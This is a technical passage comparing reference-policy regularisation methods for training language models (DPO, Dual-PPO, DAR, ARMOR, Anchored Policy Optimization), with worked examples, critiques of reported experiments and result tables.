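where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bracket is the difference between the two reference log-ratios.

Suppose people prefer A to the dull answer B 73% of the time, as the scores in the example imply. At β = 0.5, the average loss is lowest when the bracket equals 2, which raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to 11. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 has the same odds, with probabilities of 84.7% for A and 7.6% for B.

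This match holds only for the responses that the data compares. If the pairs contain only A and B, a policy that gives A 10%, B 0.9% and C 89.1% has the same loss. DPO never samples new text during training, so the problem would not show up in the loss. Preference data also often has only one label per pair. If that label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the bracket grows, and no finite distance from the reference is optimal. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards grew without limit and even preferred responses could end up with almost no probability.

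Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data, the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Whether it does depends partly on the reference policy. By the earlier odds formula, the optimal policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 30%, so its log-odds are −3.4, and the reward gap is 1 point. At β = 0.5 the reward adds 2, which brings the log-odds to −1.4, and the optimal policy still produces the rejected response about four times as often. The preferred response becomes more likely only if β is below about 0.29.

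That conclusion seems too strong. The derivation of DPO's loss does not use the sign of the total. In this example, with enough labels and a flexible enough policy, the loss is lowest at the same log-odds of −1.4. Both methods then reach the same policy, which favours the response people like less. The mistaken assumption is that matching RLHF guarantees agreement with human preferences. The paper acknowledges that RLHF also produces such a policy, but treats this as a proper trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference.

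The paper's more practical point is that the gradient weakens during training. It contains the factor σ(−β · bracket), which starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the bracket grows. In the example at β = 0.5, the factor has fallen to 0.15 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training can therefore lower the loss and slow down while the policy still favours the rejected response. As a remedy, the paper proposes Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a constraint that favours the preferred response at the optimum. Before using DPO, developers can also check how often the reference strongly favours the rejected response by computing its log-odds on their preference pairs.

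### Combining two KL penalties

Unlike DPO, RLHF with PPO restrains both each update and total drift. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these two limits increasingly conflict, because the policy has to stay near both while the old policy moves away from the reference. They put both limits into one objective:

E[A(x, y)] − β · [ α · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_old) ]

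where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the penalty that belongs to the reference. Both KL terms average over text from the current policy, so we can add them inside the average:

E[ log π_θ − α · log π_ref − (1 − α) · log π_old ] = KL(π_θ ‖ π_mix) − log N

π_mix = π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α) / N

N is the sum that makes the probabilities of π_mix add up to 1. N does not depend on the current policy, so the two penalties are equivalent to one penalty towards π_mix. π_mix is a geometric average, which stays low when either policy gives a response a low probability. If C has a probability of 0.1% under the reference and 10% under the old policy, it has about 1% under π_mix at α = 0.5.

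The penalty towards the old policy slows training without changing the policy it converges to. Once the policy stops moving, π_θ equals π_old, so the second KL and its gradient are zero, leaving an ordinary reference penalty with coefficient α · β. In the three-response example with β = 1 and α = 0.5, exact optimisation gives C a share of 1.0% after one round and 2.8% after two. The share eventually levels off at 7.7%, the optimum for an ordinary penalty with β = 0.5. At α = 0, the only penalty is towards the old policy, which changes every round, and C's share eventually approaches 100%.

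He et al. first tested the idea in PPO by adding both log-ratios to the reward. They tried one version without clipping, called Dual-PPO, and one with it, called Dual-PPO-Clip. They trained Qwen2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and evaluated it on 1,000 test prompts, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge.

| Method | Reward | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
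| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The judge appears to be the same model that supplied the training reward, so these figures cannot show whether the policies exploited that model's errors. The methods also differed in their training settings as well as in the second penalty. PPO made four passes over each batch, while the dual versions made one pass at three times PPO's learning rate. PPO's reference coefficient was 0.03, while α · β was 0.006 for Dual-PPO and 0.009 for Dual-PPO-Clip. The weaker reference penalty may therefore explain part of the gain.

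### From penalty to weight

The main method in the paper, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), uses the combined penalty without policy gradients. The optimum of the objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α · π_old(y | x)^(1−α) · e^(A/β)

DAR trains the policy to imitate this target by maximising the average of log π_θ(y | x) over responses from π*. The available responses come from the old policy, so each one needs the weight π*/π_old. Dividing by π_old leaves

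weight = (π_ref / π_old)^α · e^(A/β)

up to a constant for each prompt. Each step is thus supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, in which better responses count more and responses that have become much more common than under the reference count less.

For example, the policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average score of 0.9, so C's advantage is 2.1. At β = 1, the advantage alone gives C a weight of 8.2, and one exact update raises C's probability from 10% to 51%. With α = 0.5, the reference factor is 0.01^0.5 = 0.1, which cuts the weight to 0.82, and C's probability falls to 9.2%. DAR can therefore lower the probability of a response that has risen too far above its reference probability, even if its advantage is positive.

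DAR caps the weight at 20, which can disable this pull. Most experiments use α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, with advantages divided by their standard deviation, so a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage factor of e^20. The reference factor brings the product below the cap only if the response's log-ratio exceeds 170 nats. For most clearly good responses, the weight is therefore 20 regardless of the reference probability. The experiment with a trained reward model uses α = β = 0.5, so the advantage factor for the same response is 7.4 and the reference factor has its full effect.

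He et al. compared DAR with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method that uses the other responses to a prompt as its baseline. A large language model supplied the rewards and a different one judged the results. The table gives average win rates over the starting model for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Qwen2-7B, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, judged by GPT-5.1 |
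|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% |

This is better evidence than the Dual-PPO comparison because the judges are separate. In the first column, much of DAR's lead comes from summaries (98.3%, compared with 83.0% for GRPO), while the two methods nearly tie on harmlessness. The gains were smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, DAR's length-corrected win rate over the starting model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO.

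The paper also shows DAR ahead on the reward–KL frontier, but the horizontal axis is not the same for all methods. For DAR, it is the weighted sum of the KL divergences from the reference policy and the old policy. At α = 0.1, a policy 20 nats from the reference and 0.5 nats from the old policy appears at 2.45 nats. The plot therefore does not show which method gets more reward at the same distance from the starting model.

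Lowering α increased performance and response length. At α = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the token that marks the end. The reference factor therefore gives some protection, even with the cap. The factor may not suit long reasoning, because it depends on the whole response. At α = 0.5, a log-ratio of 100 nats multiplies the weight by e^(−50), which removes the response from training unless its advantage factor is enormous.

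### ARMOR and the limits of a KL penalty

Huang and colleagues built the reference policy into the ratio because a KL penalty had not solved a problem they met when training a model to reason on questions with checkable answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no reference penalty, the share of correct answers in training kept rising, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition peaked and then fell. An answer checker scored the answers in both cases, so the decline looks more like overfitting than exploitation of a faulty reward model.

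When training resumed from the best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the reference policy, penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in the loss delayed the collapse without preventing it. A coefficient of 1 prevented the collapse but also stopped the model from improving. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration.

Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL, which lets a policy concentrate on a few of the reference's solutions and abandon the rest. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Their main runs used k3 as a loss, which on freshly sampled text has the gradient of a forward KL at each token, and runs with k2 followed the same pattern. Both estimators use only text that the policy still writes, so neither can do much to restore a line of reasoning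 that the policy has stopped sampling.

The first part of ARMOR addresses this by adding text from the reference policy. For each problem, the reference policy generates four solutions, and one correct solution is added to 15 responses from the old policy. Training skips problems that the reference policy fails on all four attempts. The extra sampling increases the compute needed for generation by about 25%.

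The second part changes the update ratio to

w_mix = [α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref] / [α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref]

where α is now the share of the trained policy in the mixture. To find where clipping begins, set w_mix to 1 ± ε and solve for the current probability:

α · π_θ = (1 ± ε) · [α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref] − (1 − α) · π_ref

π_θ = (1 ± ε) · π_old ± ε · [(1 − α)/α] · π_ref

The first term is PPO's usual boundary, and the second widens the interval in proportion to the reference probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 under the old policy and 0.4 under the reference, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The second term is 0.08, so the interval widens from 0.08–0.12 to 0–0.20.

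The experiments used much less mixing, with α = 0.9375 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and α = 0.875 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In this example, those values give intervals of only 0.075–0.125 and 0.069–0.131, respectively. The mixed ratio also weakens the gradient, because part of the ratio does not change with the current policy. At the first step on a batch, the gradient is the usual one multiplied by α · π_old / [α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref]. This factor is 0.2 in the example with α = 0.5 and 0.79 with α = 0.9375. The probability of a token that the reference favours can therefore move further before clipping begins, but each sample changes it less.

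ARMOR raised accuracy beyond the point where ordinary training peaked. The mathematics column shows the average score on three competition tests. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and method | Mathematics | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 38.3 | 43.9 |
| + ARMOR | 45.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 | 49.9 | 65.6 |
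| + ARMOR | 54.3 | 56.3 | 68.9 |

When Huang and colleagues combined ARMOR with QAE, which computes advantages differently, performance in mathematics improved by 1.7 points but both general scores fell slightly. They selected every checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, one of the three mathematics tests.

The ablations tested the mixed ratio and the reference solutions separately. The mixed ratio alone reached a higher peak than DAPO but then collapsed. Reference solutions alone kept training stable, but at a lower accuracy. Widening the ordinary clipping interval by a fixed amount did not close that gap, so the benefit of the mixed ratio seems to depend on the reference probabilities.

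ARMOR does not limit total drift, because the current policy repeatedly replaces the reference. This happened every 160 steps in the main Qwen2.5 runs. In the Qwen3 run it happened at every step for the first 180 steps, during which clipping the mixed ratio was equivalent to ordinary clipping with a wider interval. ARMOR would also do little to stop a faulty reward model from making the gibberish C more likely. C's reference probability is so small that it hardly changes the interval, so C's probability could still rise by about 20% per batch.

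### Anchoring only after errors

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference only when a response is wrong. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probability of other tokens, and the most likely ones gain the most. Good alternatives that have become rare gain almost nothing. A KL penalty could restore them, but it would also discourage the policy from becoming more confident in correct answers. Anchored Policy Optimization shares its abbreviation with *APO* (Wang, 2025), a different method whose "reference" is the old policy.

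The anchor is the set of eight tokens to which the reference policy assigns the highest probability at each position. To choose the set's size, Wang and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the correct solutions to 1,000 problems. The model ranked the actual next token first 83.8% of the time and in its top eight 97.5% of the time. But if the misses were independent, all the tokens in a 100-token solution would be in the top eight only 8% of the time. The method still allows tokens outside the set.

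When a token has a negative advantage, the method removes that token from the set, so that it does not raise and lower the same probability. For the remaining tokens S, it computes an anchor ratio and subtracts a multiple of it from the update ratio:

r_anchor = (sum of π_θ over S) / (sum of π_ref over S)

adjusted ratio = λ · π_θ/π_old − b · r_anchor

with λ = 1.05 and b = 0.1 by default. Suppose the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.6 under the reference but only 0.3 under the current policy. The anchor ratio is 0.5, and at the first step on a batch the adjusted ratio is 1.05 − 0.05 = 1.00. Because the advantage is negative, training lowers this quantity, which means lowering the sampled token and raising the others. Tokens with a positive advantage keep the ordinary ratio.

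This pulls the policy back towards the reference's likely tokens, but it has two weaknesses. First, clipping applies to the adjusted ratio, so with a lower bound of 0.8 the whole gradient disappears at the first step if the anchor ratio exceeds 2.5, and the method does not even lower the wrong token's probability. Second, the pull on each alternative is proportional to its current probability. Wang and colleagues value this because it preserves the policy's ranking of the alternatives, but a token with a probability of one in 100,000 receives almost no help, so the method is better at preserving alternatives than at restoring those that have already become very unlikely.

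They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single attempts. Pass@K is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts, with K = 256 on three benchmarks and 16 on the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, Pass@1 / Pass@K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@1 / Pass@K | Llama-3.2-3B, Pass@1 / Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
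| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

The anchored method had the highest average of the three training methods in every column. Its lead was small for Llama, and Llama's Pass@K remained well below the untrained model's. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers also tried a KL penalty that applied only to errors. It reached 46.8% on Pass@1, better than the full penalty but below plain GRPO. The timing of the penalty therefore explains only part of the difference. Setting b to zero, which removes the anchor but keeps the stronger push against errors, gave 48.9%.

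On one benchmark, the variety of the Llama model's samples, measured as 1 minus Self-BLEU, rose from 0.267 with GRPO to 0.283. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases different samples share. Average entropy per token rose from 0.405 to 0.485 nats.

Because the anchor acts directly only on errors, the method depends on a reward that identifies them correctly, and a learned reward can fail to do so. In the three-response example, the reward model scores C highly, so C has a positive advantage and the anchor never acts on it directly.

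### Comparing the methods

| Method | What is anchored | Pull back after drift | Added cost | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with reference denominator | Each token's total movement | None for a token past its bound in the rewarded direction | Reference probabilities for every token | Mathematics accuracy, only for responses written by the reference |
| DPO | The difference between two log-ratios in each pair | Only for pairs in the data | Reference probabilities, computed once for fixed pairs | The 2026 analysis discussed here is mainly theoretical |
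| Dual-PPO | The reward for each token | Yes, with long-run strength α · β | A second log-ratio in the reward | Reward and win rate from one judge |
| DAR | The weight of each response | Yes, unless the cap on weights hides it | 12.5 minutes per batch, against 12.9 for GRPO and 14.1 for PPO | Win rates, reward, length and missing endings |
| ARMOR | The sampled text and the clipping interval | Through correct reference solutions | About 25% more generation | Accuracy in mathematics, science and general knowledge |
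| Anchored Policy Optimization | The reference's top eight tokens | Only after errors, and weak for rare tokens | Reference probabilities for eight tokens per position | Mathematics accuracy, variety and entropy |

The accuracy results for ARMOR and Anchored Policy Optimization don't measure fluency. A checker that compares final answers gives full marks to a solution with the right answer even if it repeats itself or changes language halfway. Self-BLEU and entropy don't measure fluency either, because garbled text can also be varied. DAR's win rates partly reflect writing quality, but a judge's overall preference mixes it with helpfulness and accuracy. The most direct evidence on writing quality in these experiments is that 8% of responses failed to end when DAR ran without its reference factor.
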